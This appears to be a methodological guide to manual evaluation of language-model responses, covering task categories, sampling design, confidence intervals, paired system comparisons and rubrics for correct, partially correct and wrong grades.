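"Turn this news article into a poem" could count as rewriting or as creative writing, and such cases are common enough to affect results. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on the study by Chatterji and colleagues, notes that people who labelled 149 conversations by topic agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.46. The study used those labels to check a program that sorted far more messages.

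A few doubtful category labels can change a score a lot. Suppose a category has 30 prompts and the model gets 18 right, or 60%. If someone decides that five of the failed prompts belong in a neighbouring category, the score rises to 72%. This can happen without dishonesty, because a prompt seems less typical of its category once a model has failed it.

It is best to label every prompt by task category before any model responds. When categories overlap, it helps to have a simple rule, such as labelling each prompt by the kind of text the user wants back. Under that rule, a request for a poem is creative writing. Two people can then label the prompts separately, and a third can settle any differences. If many prompts still fit two categories, it is better to merge the categories than to report a difference between them that depends on who did the labelling.

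Researchers also notice patterns after they have seen the results. Mazeika and colleagues reported that the agents' successes were mostly creative projects, especially audio and image work, along with writing and data retrieval. Judging by the six agents' success rates, this describes only about two dozen successes, some of which may be the same project done by different agents. The pattern may well be real and is worth reporting, but nobody had defined "projects that AI agents tend to do well" as a category in advance, and the description gives no success rate for audio work. To get one, researchers would have to define the category and then test agents on new projects from it.

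### Difficulty as a second axis

Two samples can cover the same categories and still differ greatly in difficulty, partly because their prompts contain different numbers of requirements. If a model meets any single requirement 90% of the time, and its failures are independent, it meets all four requirements of a prompt like the one about Swedish cities 66% of the time, and all eight requirements of a longer prompt 43% of the time. Real failures are not fully independent, so the drop is usually less steep, but prompts with more requirements still produce lower scores.

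A category of task can look weak because its prompts are harder than those in other categories. If the classification prompts have one requirement each and the writing prompts have five, a lower score on writing may reflect the number of requirements rather than the kind of work. Researchers can avoid this by including easy and hard prompts in every category, and by reporting how many requirements each prompt has so that readers can compare the categories.

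Length is only one kind of difficulty. Sharma and colleagues labelled each of their prompts on three scales:

| Scale | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual breadth | one topic or source | 2–5 loosely linked topics or sources | more than 5 sources, or clearly separate fields |
| Logical nesting | one step of reasoning | 2–3 steps that build on each other | 4 or more steps |
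| Exploration | everything specified | 1–2 things left open | 3 or more things left open |

A question about a capital city is at the lowest level of nesting. A request for advice on moving into a career "with strong future growth" is at the highest level of exploration, because the person hasn't said what they can do, what they want to earn or how long they are willing to retrain.

Open-ended prompts matter particularly for manual grading because graders have to decide what the user probably meant. Graders who give different grades may have interpreted the prompt differently. If all the open-ended prompts are in one category, that category may have both a low score and poor agreement between graders.

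Three scales with three levels each give 27 combinations, or 243 across nine domains. A study of this size, with 101 prompts, cannot cover them all. A small study can instead use two levels, easy and hard, and balance them within each category.

For larger pieces of work, researchers can also measure difficulty by the time a person needs. Projects in the Remote Labor Index took freelancers a median of 11.5 hours, and the average time was close to that of a random sample of Upwork jobs. Any measure of difficulty has to come from the prompt or from people's work on it, because if researchers call a prompt hard when the tested models fail it, those models will score low on hard prompts by definition.

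People may ask politely, give orders or tell the model to hurry up, so Gu and colleagues also labelled prompts by style and attitude. Researchers running a small study can't report on each of these separately, but they can avoid writing every prompt in the same neat, formal voice.

### Categories with few prompts or none

A study can't support claims about a category for which it has no prompts, even if that category seems similar to one it tested. A model that summarises well may still be poor at extraction. Researchers should name the untested categories next to the headline score, as in "the model followed 72% of instructions for summarising, rewriting and free writing; we did not test classification or extraction".

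When a category has only a few prompts, researchers should report the count, such as "4 of 6 correct", because "67%" implies more precision than six prompts can provide. These prompts can still count towards the overall average, and if a model gets all six wrong, that is a good reason to test more. But six prompts are too few to rank models within the category, and usually too few to show that a model is better at one kind of task than another. The number needed depends on the size of the difference researchers want to detect.

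Researchers can reasonably merge small categories if they choose the groups in advance. A tree like DINGO's makes this easy, since small categories can go into the one above them. The score then describes only the larger group. If "working with a supplied text" contains 40 summaries and six extractions, its score mostly measures summarising, so the report should give both counts.

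## How should prompts be drawn, and how many are enough?

After choosing their categories, researchers have to decide which prompts to grade and how many. Both decisions affect the standard error, which is roughly how far a sample's score typically falls from the score for the whole pool. The formula used earlier, √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), assumes the simplest method, a random draw from a single pool.

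### Random and stratified draws

In a simple random sample of 100 prompts, every possible set of 100 is equally likely. A researcher can get one by shuffling the pool with a random number generator and taking the first 100. Without the shuffle, the first 100 may cover only a few tasks, because many files list their prompts task by task.

A random draw can leave a small category nearly empty. If free writing makes up a tenth of a pool of 1,000 prompts, a sample of 100 will contain 10 free-writing prompts on average, but about one sample in 20 will have five or fewer. Stratified sampling prevents this by fixing the number from each category in advance. The researcher can do this with one shuffled list, going down it and taking prompts from each category until that category is full. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, drew questions this way and used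 the same shuffled list for all 19 systems they compared. If a prompt turns out to be unusable, the next one on the list in its category can replace it.

To get a score for the whole pool, the researcher multiplies each category's average by the category's share of the pool and adds up the results:

stratified mean = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + W₃p₃ + …

W is a category's share of the pool and p is the share of its graded responses that were correct. If n is the number graded in the category, the variance of the stratified mean is

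variance = W₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + W₂²p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ + …

and the standard error is its square root. These formulas work for the strict and lenient scores, where each response counts as 0 or 1. For the half-credit score, the variance of the grades within each category replaces p(1 − p).

### Dividing the sample among the categories

Proportional allocation gives each category the same share of the sample as it has of the pool, while equal allocation gives every category the same number of prompts. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024), a paper on shrinking large public tests, describes earlier work that sampled by sub-topic and could still rank models without much loss.

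Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, divides a fixed number of prompts among categories so that the overall score has the smallest possible standard error. Each category gets prompts in proportion to its weight in the overall score multiplied by the standard deviation of its grades. A category where the model nearly always succeeds gets fewer prompts than its weight alone would give it, because its grades vary little and a few prompts are enough to estimate its score.

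Suppose the pool has 1,000 prompts and researchers can grade 100 responses. The table shows the model's true success rates, which the researchers would not know, and how many prompts each rule would draw.

| Category | Share of pool | True success rate | Proportional | Neyman | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.5 | 0.8 | 50 | 46 | 25 |
| Summarising | 0.2 | 0.7 | 20 | 21 | 25 |
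| Rewriting | 0.2 | 0.5 | 20 | 23 | 25 |
| Free writing | 0.1 | 0.3 | 10 | 10 | 25 |

The true mean is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.67. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

| Method | Overall score | Free writing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 4.7 | about 14.5, depending on the draw |
| Proportional | 4.4 | 14.5 |
| Neyman | 4.4 | 14.5 |
| Equal | 4.9 | 9.2 |

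Stratifying barely improves the precision of the overall score. The variance of a single grade in this pool is 0.67 × 0.33, or about 0.221, of which 0.193 comes from differences between prompts in the same category and 0.028 from differences between categories. Proportional allocation removes only the second part, so 100 prompts become about as informative as 115 drawn at random, even though success rates here range from 30% to 80%. *Rank-Reliable Teacher-Guided Fitness Approximation for Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (2026), a paper on designing small neural networks, includes a proof that proportional stratification is never less precise than a simple random draw of the same size. It is therefore a safe choice, but its main benefit is ensuring that every category is in the sample.

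Narrower categories could remove more of the variance if the prompts in each were more alike, but each category needs enough prompts to give a usable average. According to *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025), narrow categories were impractical for Pinterest's search tests while people did the labelling, because each category needed so many queries.

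Compared with proportional allocation, equal allocation makes the overall score slightly less precise but cuts the error for free writing by more than a third. A compromise of 40 classification prompts and 20 from each of the other categories gives a standard error of 4.5 points overall and 10.2 for free writing. For a study that reports results by category, this compromise seems better than strict proportionality.

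Whenever the sample's shares differ from the pool's, the researcher must apply the weights. The plain average of the four success rates, which is the even-coverage score, is 0.575, nearly ten points below the true mean. Grading more prompts will not close this gap, because the even-coverage score counts the four rates equally instead of weighting them by their shares of the pool.

### Why Neyman allocation rarely helps

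Neyman allocation gains almost nothing here because the standard deviation of yes/no grades changes little unless a model almost always succeeds or almost always fails. It is 0.50 at a success rate of 50%, 0.46 at 30% or 70%, and 0.40 at 80%, but falls to 0.22 at 95%.

Researchers also have to estimate these standard deviations before they can use the rule. *ReLE* (2026), a test of Chinese language models, estimates them from a pilot of 5% of the questions in each category. In a pool of 1,000 prompts, that would mean five free-writing prompts. A model with a true success rate of 30% would fail all five about 17% of the time. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and a researcher who followed the formula literally would grade no more free writing. *ReLE* also sets the allocation separately for each model, which makes it harder to compare models on the same prompts.

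Allocating prompts by poor variance estimates can give a less accurate result than a plain random draw. Saldías, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation*, took translations that people had already graded in full and simulated grading only some of them, using documents as strata. For English to German, the average error was 0.171 with random draws and 0.158 with proportional allocation, on a scale from 0 to 25. When they estimated each document's variance from automatic scores and applied the Neyman rule, the error rose to 0.213. For Chinese to English, the three figures were 0.290, 0.250 and 0.356. With strata built from automatic scores, Liu and colleagues found that unequal allocation halved the squared error for one system and raised it by 72% for another. Without good earlier data on similar models, proportional allocation with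 a minimum number of prompts for small categories is the better plan.

### The pool or the wider world

The standard errors above apply when the 1,000 prompts are a sample from a much larger population. If researchers only want the score for these 1,000 prompts, they can multiply the standard error for simple random sampling by √(1 − 100/1,000), or about 0.95, which reduces it from 4.7 to 4.5 points. If they graded all 1,000, this error would be zero.

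*New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, calls the score on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and the score on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Generalized accuracy has wider intervals because a different set of questions would have given a different score. Two models can therefore differ clearly on one benchmark even when there isn't good evidence that they differ on similar questions. Most readers of a manual grading study want to know how models handle requests the researchers never saw, so the wider interval is usually the right one to report.

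### How wide the margins are

At a success rate of 50%, where the uncertainty is greatest, the 95% margin of error is about 18 points either way with 30 prompts, 13 with 60 and 6 with 300. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts, so cutting it from 6 points to 3 takes about 1,200.

A study can therefore have a fairly precise overall score and very imprecise category scores. With 300 prompts spread evenly over five categories, each category has 60 prompts and a margin of up to 13 points. The margin for the difference between two such categories is about 18 points, so scores of 60% for summarising and 50% for rewriting are weak evidence that the model is better at summarising. To reduce each category's margin to 10 points, researchers need nearly 100 prompts per category.

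The number of prompts needed depends on what the study has to report. Three hundred are plenty to show that a model follows about half of its instructions rather than three quarters, but too few to tell 70% from 73%. These estimates do not account for grading errors.

The usual 95% confidence interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works poorly on small samples. If a model gets 15 out of 15 right, the margin is zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this interval on simulated results with known success rates. Even with 100 questions, it contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely.

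The Wilson interval for a proportion p from n prompts, with z = 1.96, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 9 correct responses out of 15, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 36% to 80%. A model with a reported success rate of 60% in a category could therefore be failing most such prompts or getting four out of five right. For 15 out of 15, the interval runs from 80% to 100%, which is much more sensible than the margin of zero given by the normal approximation.

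The Wilson interval needs yes/no grades, so it suits only the strict and lenient scores. For the half-credit score, researchers should calculate the standard error from the spread of the grades. In the earlier example with 60 correct, 20 partially correct and 20 wrong responses, this standard error is 4.0 points. Putting the half-credit score of 0.70 into the yes/no formula gives 4.6 instead. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, points out that the report on Meta's Llama 3 models made this mistake with other fractional scores. The mistake makes the margins too wide, which is safer than making them too narrow.

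Language models can respond differently to the same prompt each time, so researchers might consider grading two responses to every prompt. Miller calculates that grading two responses cuts the variance of the score by a third if prompts are spread evenly from impossible to trivially easy. Grading twice as many prompts once each takes the same number of grades and cuts the variance by half, so new prompts are a better use of money when grading is the main expense.

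### Prompts that belong together

All these margins assume the prompts are independent, but they often aren't, because a model that misunderstands a task tends to get most prompts from that task wrong. The same can happen when several prompts use the same article, or perhaps when one person wrote many of them. Statisticians call such groups clusters.

For clusters of m prompts each, the variance of the score grows by a factor known as the design effect:

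design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between grades on prompts from the same cluster. If ρ = 0, prompts from the same cluster are as informative as independent ones. If ρ = 1, every prompt in a cluster gets the same grade, so grading more than one adds no information.

The Linköping study used 20 tasks with 15 prompts each. If ρ were 0.2, the design effect would be 1 + 14 × 0.2 = 3.8, and the 300 prompts would be as informative about new tasks as roughly 79 independent prompts (300/3.8). The table shows other ways of dividing 300 prompts at the same correlation.

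| Tasks | Prompts per task | Design effect | Equivalent independent prompts | Margin at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 6.8 | 44 | 15 points |
| 20 | 15 | 3.8 | 79 | 11 points |
| 60 | 5 | 1.8 | 167 | 8 points |
| 100 | 3 | 1.4 | 214 | 7 points |
| 300 | 1 | 1.0 | 300 | 6 points |

Adding prompts to the same 20 tasks hardly helps. With 30 prompts per task, the sample of 600 is equivalent to 88 independent prompts, and no number of prompts from those 20 tasks could be equivalent to more than 100 independent prompts. Using more tasks with fewer prompts each is better, although graders then have more tasks to learn and the scores for individual tasks are unreliable.

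The design effect matters only if the researcher wants to generalize to other tasks. For a score on these 20 tasks alone, the tasks are strata because all of them are in the sample, and the margin is about 5 points instead of 11. The 11-point margin also assumes that the tasks were chosen at random, so it would be optimistic for the hand-picked Linköping tasks.

The correlation of 0.2 is only an illustration, and real values vary widely. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured about 0.74 in a set of school maths problems where each template has many variants, and about 0.03 for software tasks from the same code repository. With 20 groups of 15, the 300 prompts would be equivalent to about 26 independent ones at the higher correlation and about 200 at the lower.

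Qiu also measured how this affects actual scores by repeatedly drawing 100 maths problems and calculating one model's score on them. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. The ordinary 95% intervals were about as wide in both cases, so with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

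Researchers can account for clusters when they calculate the standard error. In Miller's method, they add up the differences between each grade in a cluster and the overall average, then square the total. They sum these squares across clusters, take the square root and divide by the number of prompts. The result is larger than the ordinary standard error when grades within a cluster tend to be high or low together, because differences in the same direction don't cancel out. In three public tests, Miller found clustered standard errors 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 times as large as the ordinary ones. The 1.88 figure is for a maths test with the same questions in several languages, so researchers who translate 50 prompts into four languages shouldn't treat them as 200 independent prompts.

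This correction is unreliable with few clusters. Qiu tested a related method, which resamples whole clusters, on samples of 40 software tasks. When the tasks came from two repositories, its 95% intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time. A better approach is to estimate ρ beforehand from earlier models' results. Data from ten earlier systems predicted, to within about 3%, how much the spread of a typical new system's scores would grow, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories. A study in a language with no earlier results can't use this approach, which is another reason to spread the prompts over many tasks.

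### Comparing two systems on the same prompts

If two systems respond to different prompts, one may score higher because it got easier ones. Giving both the same prompts removes that difference. The variance of the gap between their scores is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive when the systems tend to succeed and fail on the same prompts, and it makes the gap more precise.

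Suppose systems A and B each respond to the same 300 prompts. A gets 210 right (70%) and B gets 192 right (64%). With only these totals, a researcher would calculate a gap of 6 points with a margin of error of 7.5, so the systems might be equally good. But suppose the grades for each prompt show that only A was right on 36 prompts, only B was right on 18, and both were right or both wrong on the other 246. The margin of error is then 4.8 points, and the interval for the gap runs from about 1 to 11 points. Comparing the systems prompt by prompt therefore gives reasonable evidence that A is better, with no extra grading.

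Researchers therefore need to keep the grade for every prompt and ideally publish it, so that others can compare a new system with an old one in the same way. If the prompts come in clusters, the clustered calculation applies to the differences between the two systems' grades.

The same reasoning helps with planning. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

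n = 7.85 × (variance of the difference on one prompt) / gap²

If exactly one of the two systems is right on 18% of prompts, as in the example, a study with 300 prompts can detect a gap of about 7 points, while detecting a gap of 3 points takes about 1,560 prompts. Miller's own example gives 969 questions for 3 points, but it uses a variance of 1/9 for the difference when its assumptions imply 1/12. The corrected figure, 727, is lower than 1,560 because Miller assumed scores that reflect each system's average success on a question, while a grader sees only one response from each.

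Sharing prompts also improves rankings of many systems. Liu and colleagues took existing human grades of 19 question-answering systems' responses to 1,000 questions and simulated rankings from 250 grades per system. The simulated rankings put 6.7% of system pairs in the wrong order when the systems shared one shuffled list of questions, compared with 7.8% when they had independent lists.

Comparing more systems makes it more likely that at least one pair will appear to differ by chance. Six systems make 15 pairs, and if all six were equally good and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 54% chance that at least one pair looked different at the 5% level. The comparisons overlap, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 shared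 questions and found that claims about which model was better held up only when the analysis accounted for both the shared questions and the number of comparisons. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of pairs, which gives a threshold of about 0.3% per pair for six systems.

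## Where are the lines between correct, partially correct and wrong?

A carefully drawn sample is of little use if graders disagree about what "partially correct" covers. The rubric has to define the term, and published rubrics define it quite differently.

### What the middle grade means in published rubrics

Doostmohammadi and colleagues gave their graders a sentence describing each grade of correctness. Joshi, Rawat and Dange (2023), in *Evaluation of large language models using an Indian language LGBTI+ lexicon*, had an evaluator answer yes or no to whether each response was correct and whether it was partially correct. *LIMA* (2023), which trained a model on only 1,000 examples, sorted 50 of its responses into fail, pass and excellent.

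Two other studies graded text intended for practical use. In *KIWI* (Xu, Lo and colleagues, 2024), the participants were researchers who asked models to revise a draft and rated each revision. Ghosh and Chan (2024), in *LL-INSTRUCT*, rated machine-written material for English tests.

An older set of labels comes from TREC, a series of workshops on text retrieval. In 2002, its question-answering systems had to return an exact answer and a news article that supported it. *Evaluating the Evaluation* (Voorhees, 2003) describes how people judged the answers.

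| Rubric | Top grade | In between | Bottom grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doostmohammadi and colleagues | accurate and complete | partly right, with inaccuracies or gaps | entirely wrong or irrelevant |
| Joshi and colleagues | right, with enough detail | at least one part right | nothing right |
| *Self-Instruct* | A: valid and satisfying | B: acceptable, with minor faults; C: relevant, with serious errors | D: irrelevant or invalid |
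| *LIMA* | excellent | pass: meets the prompt's requirements | fail: does not meet them |
| Xu and colleagues | followed the instruction | followed it partially | ignored it, or made the text worse |
| Ghosh and Chan | valid and ready to use | valid after some editing | invalid |
| Voorhees | right | not exact: words missing or too many; not supported: the article doesn't back the answer | wrong |

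The middle grade in the Linköping study, "somewhat correct", covers both incomplete responses and responses that contain an error, which affect users differently. Suppose someone asks for four side effects of a drug. If the response lists only three real ones, the user can see that it is incomplete, but if it adds an invented fourth, the user can't tell from the list that anything is wrong.

Joshi and colleagues set a very low bar for partial correctness, since any correct information was enough. GPT-3 described 68% of their 38 terms correctly and 82% at least partially. ChatGPT managed 50% and 76%. It was therefore 18 points behind GPT-3 on one question and only about 5 behind on the other. (These are each model's best results from three wordings of the prompt, so they are somewhat flattering.)

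The middle grade in *LIMA*, "pass", meant that a response met the requirements of the prompt, so it would count as correct under most other rubrics. Of the 50 responses, 6 failed, 19 passed and 25 were excellent. The model therefore followed 88% of the prompts, but a reader who took "pass" to mean "partially correct" would count only the excellent responses as correct and calculate a score of 50%.

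In TREC, an inexact answer was usually wrong only in form. The 2002 scores gave no credit for inexact or unsupported answers. NIST's *QA Judgments*, a summary of the track's methods, describes a strict score that counted unsupported answers as wrong and a lenient score that counted them as correct.

A fourth level can separate small faults from large ones. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) grades proofs with minor errors "almost" and proofs with significant errors "partial". Grades B and C in *Self-Instruct* differ in a similar way. If researchers merge those two levels to get a three-level scale, a response with one small fault gets the same grade as one with serious errors.

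People who work from short definitions often disagree about the middle grade. Three assessors judged every answer in the 2002 TREC data. They disagreed on about half of the 3,725 answers that at least one of them considered better than wrong, and a third of all disagreements were between "right" and "not exact". For a question about who Tom Cruise was married to, some accepted "Kidman" and others insisted on "Nicole Kidman". Ghosh and Chan's graders also disagreed mostly about whether material was ready to use or needed editing. A rubric therefore needs rulings on particular kinds of response as well as definitions.

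### Kinds of partial success

When a response misses one of several demands, "partially correct" is usually the right grade, as long as the rest is still useful. Some rubrics for factual questions are stricter. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (2025) counts "Malia" as incorrect when the expected answer is "Sasha and Malia Obama". *ATLAS* (2025), a science test, gives no credit unless every part of the answer is right. Such rubrics are strict because the person who asked may not realise that something is missing. This is a good reason when a question has a fixed answer, but a weaker one when a letter makes four of the five points the user wanted.

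Right content in the wrong format should normally get "partially correct", because the user can fix the format with little effort. If the prompt makes clear that a program will read the response, "wrong" is fairer, since a program that expects the label *troligt* can't use the synonym *sannolikt*. TREC's organisers refused credit for a different reason. They wanted to know whether systems could tell exactly where an answer began and ended. A format error doesn't make the content less true, but that justifies full credit only in a study that grades format separately.

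A right answer with a false addition is harder to grade. *Cortex* (2026), which used an LLM judge on short factual questions, instructed the judge to mark any answer that "adds a false claim" as incorrect. This prevents a model from gaining credit by listing several possible answers, and it makes sense because a user can't tell which part is false. But under this rule, one wrong date would make an entire 500-word response incorrect. A reasonable rule for longer responses is "partially correct" if the false claim is a side detail, and "wrong" if it contradicts the answer or would lead the user to do the wrong thing. Xu and colleagues did not require their graders to check facts, so a revision with an error in it could get the top grade. They wanted to know whether the model had made the requested change, and treated factual accuracy as a separate problem.

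How to grade a response in the wrong language depends on the purpose of the study. If the prompt asks for a translation into English, a response in any other language is wrong. Joshi and colleagues marked GPT-Neo's output wrong when it only wrote the Indian word in its native script. If someone writes a prompt in a less-resourced language and the model gives a good response in English, a study of how well the model serves speakers of that language should also mark it wrong. The response could be marked "partially correct" because many speakers also read English and would still get some help, and because this would separate it from responses that don't address the prompt at all. Graders can instead record that difference by writing a short reason, such as "wrong language", next to the grade.

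A refusal is wrong if the model could and should have done the task. It is correct if the model should have refused or if nobody could have answered the prompt. TREC applied this rule to the 46 of its 500 questions that had no known answer in the collection, and gave systems credit for reporting that there was none. *Cortex* and *ATLAS* instead give refusals their own label. The argument for a separate label is that "I don't know" does less harm than a confident false answer, and scoring them the same rewards guessing. A study using the three-way scale can get the same benefit by reporting how many responses were refusals.

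A model that replies with a question is correct if it needs missing information, such as the article when the prompt is "Summarise the attached article" and nobody attached one, but wrong if the prompt already contains everything it needs to answer. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* counts a request for clarification as "not attempted" when the model makes no attempt at an answer. This avoids penalising caution or guessing how the model would have continued, which a study that grades single responses can't observe. When a prompt is merely vague, the best response is often a reasonable attempt followed by a question, and graders can mark the attempt as usual.

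Graders need a stated tolerance for numerical answers. *SleuthBench* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues, 2026) accepts answers within 5% of the reference, so 104 is correct when the reference is 100. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) requires a match to the last significant figure. Both rules can be sensible. A tolerance suits *SleuthBench* because it asks models to estimate patterns in data, where small differences in method change the result. Dates rarely allow any tolerance, but TREC's assessors disagreed about whether April 19, 1999 was wrong or only inexact when the answer was April 20.

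### Grading content, relevance and fluency separately

The Linköping graders gave each response separate grades for correctness, relatedness and naturalness (how fluent the language was), because a response can be fluent and on topic but false. A single grade would have hidden information about two of the configurations they tested in English.

| Configuration | Naturalness | Relatedness | Correctness | Average |
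|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (13 billion parameters), trained on English data | 99 | 73 | 47 | 73.0 |
| GPT-SW3, trained on English and Swedish data | 99 | 81 | 35 | 71.7 |

GPT-SW3 was better than Llama 2 at staying on topic and keeping to the format, but much worse at getting the answer right. Their averages differ by only 1.3 points, so a developer who saw only the averages would think the two models were about equally good, and wouldn't know that GPT-SW3 needs better answers while Llama 2 needs more work on format.

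Separate grades also make disagreements easier to resolve. If one grader marks down a clumsy but accurate response and another doesn't, a single grade doesn't show whether they disagree about the facts or about the importance of style. Some disagreement remains even with separate criteria. *Autorubric* (2026) found that disputes about factual accuracy often arose when an omission was counted as a factual gap in one grading but not in the other, so the rubric should state which criterion covers omissions.

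The drawback of using three criteria is that each response requires three decisions, some of which may add nothing. All 12 configurations in the Linköping study scored 98 or 99 for naturalness, so that grade could not distinguish them. A study of current models in English can probably leave fluency out, but fluency may be the most informative of the three criteria in a language that models write badly. A short pilot will show whether the fluency scores vary.

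An alternative that takes less work is a single three-way grade, with a reason for every response that isn't fully correct. Xu and colleagues required a written comment with every rating, then had GPT-4 sort the comments on 760 imperfect revisions. The most common fault, at 31%, was a change that the user hadn't asked for. In 21% of cases the model had ignored the instruction, and in 11% it had broken a constraint such as length or position. The ratings alone could not have shown that unrequested changes were more common than ignored instructions. If graders pick the reason from a short list, nobody has to sort comments later, but unexpected kinds of failure are easier to miss.

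### A decision procedure

Graders can apply the three grades more consistently if they start from the prompt's demands:

1. Before looking at any response, list what the prompt demands. Include obvious demands that it leaves unstated, such as responding in the user's language or leaving the rest of a text alone when editing one sentence.
2. Mark the essential demands. A demand is essential if a response that fails it is of no real use to the person who asked, even if everything else is right.
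3. If the response fails an essential demand, grade it wrong.
4. If it meets every essential demand but fails another one, grade it partially correct. If it meets them all, grade it correct.

The essential requirement in the prompt about Swedish cities is that the names are Swedish cities beginning with S. Alphabetical order is not essential, so the misordered list is partially correct.

Several recent rubrics treat essential demands in a similar way. The critical failures in *How2Everything* are failures to meet such demands. *LabOPBench* (2026), a test of laboratory decisions, gives 0 out of 3 if the core judgement is wrong and 2 if it is right but the response leaves out important evidence or steps. *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026) scores physics research out of ten in half-point steps, but whether the research question counts as resolved depends on a separate set of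 requirements for each question, not on the total.

Adding up points can give a very different result. Sharma and colleagues give mandatory criteria a weight of 4 or 5, but the final score is still a weighted sum that includes optional criteria. Suppose a task has one mandatory criterion with weight 5 and five optional ones with weight 3 each. A response that meets only the optional criteria scores 15 out of 20, or 75%, while the procedure above would grade it as wrong. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 60% can mean either dangerous gaps or a lack of polish.

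In *KIWI*, a user asked for a definition of "clarification question" as the first sentence of a text. The model added the definition but put it somewhere else. The response is partially correct because it includes the definition, which is essential, and gets only the position wrong.

Another prompt, from *Self-Instruct*, asked the model to make "David wears a hat everyday" alliterative by replacing words with synonyms. The reference answer was "David dons a derby daily". The model returned the original sentence with "everyday" split into two words. This response is wrong under the procedure because it adds no alliteration, which was the whole point of the request, though it might earn some credit on a checklist for being good English and keeping the meaning. The *Self-Instruct* graders gave it a D.

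The procedure works less well on a prompt for an outline of a blog post about last-minute gift ideas, in a relaxed and casual tone. The model's outline was "Introduction", "List of Gift Ideas" and "Conclusion". It meets the essential demands because it is an outline, has sections and is about gifts, but it lacks the tone, so it is partially correct. That seems generous for an outline with so little content, and the *Self-Instruct* graders gave it a C, their grade for serious errors. If researchers added "specific enough to be useful" as an essential demand, the response would be wrong. But graders would disagree about what is specific enough far more often than about whether a list has three names.

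The procedure also has no middle grade for prompts with only one demand. In one *Self-Instruct* example, the model had to give the code of "a light red color with a medium light shade of pink", and it gave the code of a different pink from the one in the reference answer. The graders gave the response a B. Under the procedure, they would have had to mark it correct or wrong, depending on whether the colour fits the description.

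The choice of essential demands also affects the score. If researchers mark every demand as essential, no response can be graded partially correct. As with category labels, two people should therefore mark the essential demands separately and settle their differences before any model responds.

### Testing and revising the rubric

New graders can disagree even when they are given a careful definition. When Chang and colleagues piloted their definition for *How2Everything*, Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa, was only 0.273. Some graders called any difference from the reference procedure a critical failure, while others overlooked indisputable failures because the instructions read well.

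The researchers revised the training material several times and added examples from both sides of the line. For instance, if the goal is to make a terracotta pot as a gift, writing a different message on it is not a critical failure. In the final round, alpha was 0.593. The revised material can't account for all of the improvement, because the researchers had also tested the candidates and kept the three who understood the task best. A study with only two available native speakers can't be as selective and may see a smaller improvement.

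Chang and colleagues also simplified the question. The final figure measures agreement on whether a response contained any critical failure. When they instead checked whether graders agreed on where the first failure occurred, alpha was 0.307. Researchers should therefore ask graders only for the detail used in the score.

A small study can run a similar pilot with about 30 responses that won't be in the final sample. The graders mark them separately, discuss every response they graded differently, and add each decision to the rubric with the response as an example. Then they grade a new batch, because agreement on responses they have already discussed shows only that they remember the discussion. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) describes a related method. The researchers compared a person's answers with those of language models on a checklist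 for judging research papers, first on papers about post-traumatic stress disorder. They then revised the items and measured agreement again across all the subject areas in their study.

The *Self-Instruct* spreadsheet contains a case that needs a written ruling. The prompt gave the words "two things are infinite" and asked for the rest of the original quotation, which is attributed to Einstein. The reference answer was "The universe and human stupidity; and I'm not sure about the universe." The response "the universe and human stupidity" got a B, while one claiming that Einstein had said the universe and human stupidity "are both infinite" got an A. Both leave out the ending, and the A response also changes the original wording. The graders may have preferred a full sentence, but a new grader couldn't know that from the definitions of A and B.

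Detailed rules are not always necessary. Xu and colleagues told graders to use their own judgement, because they wanted to know whether each revision had helped the person who asked for it. Relying on judgement works best when graders rate responses to their own prompts, as most did in that study. A grader who sees someone else's prompt has to guess what the person wanted, and two graders may guess differently.

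The rubric should stay fixed once the main grading starts. If a new kind of case forces a change, the graders need to regrade the earlier responses it affects. Otherwise they will have applied different standards to early and late responses, and a model could gain or lose because its responses happened to come late.

### Checklists and overall judgements

A checklist of yes/no questions, like the one in *INFOBENCH*, shows where a response failed. The marks are also easier to check than a single grade, because two graders who disagree can see which questions they answered differently.

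People don't always agree more on single items than on an overall judgement. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), raters of students' written answers agreed less on individual criteria than on overall performance. This may be partly because two raters who are strict about different items can still reach the same total. Splitting a vague judgement into items also doesn't help much if the items are vague. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), people who marked checklist items as pass, fail or not applicable reached a kappa of 0.619, but agreed less on the more subjective qualities.

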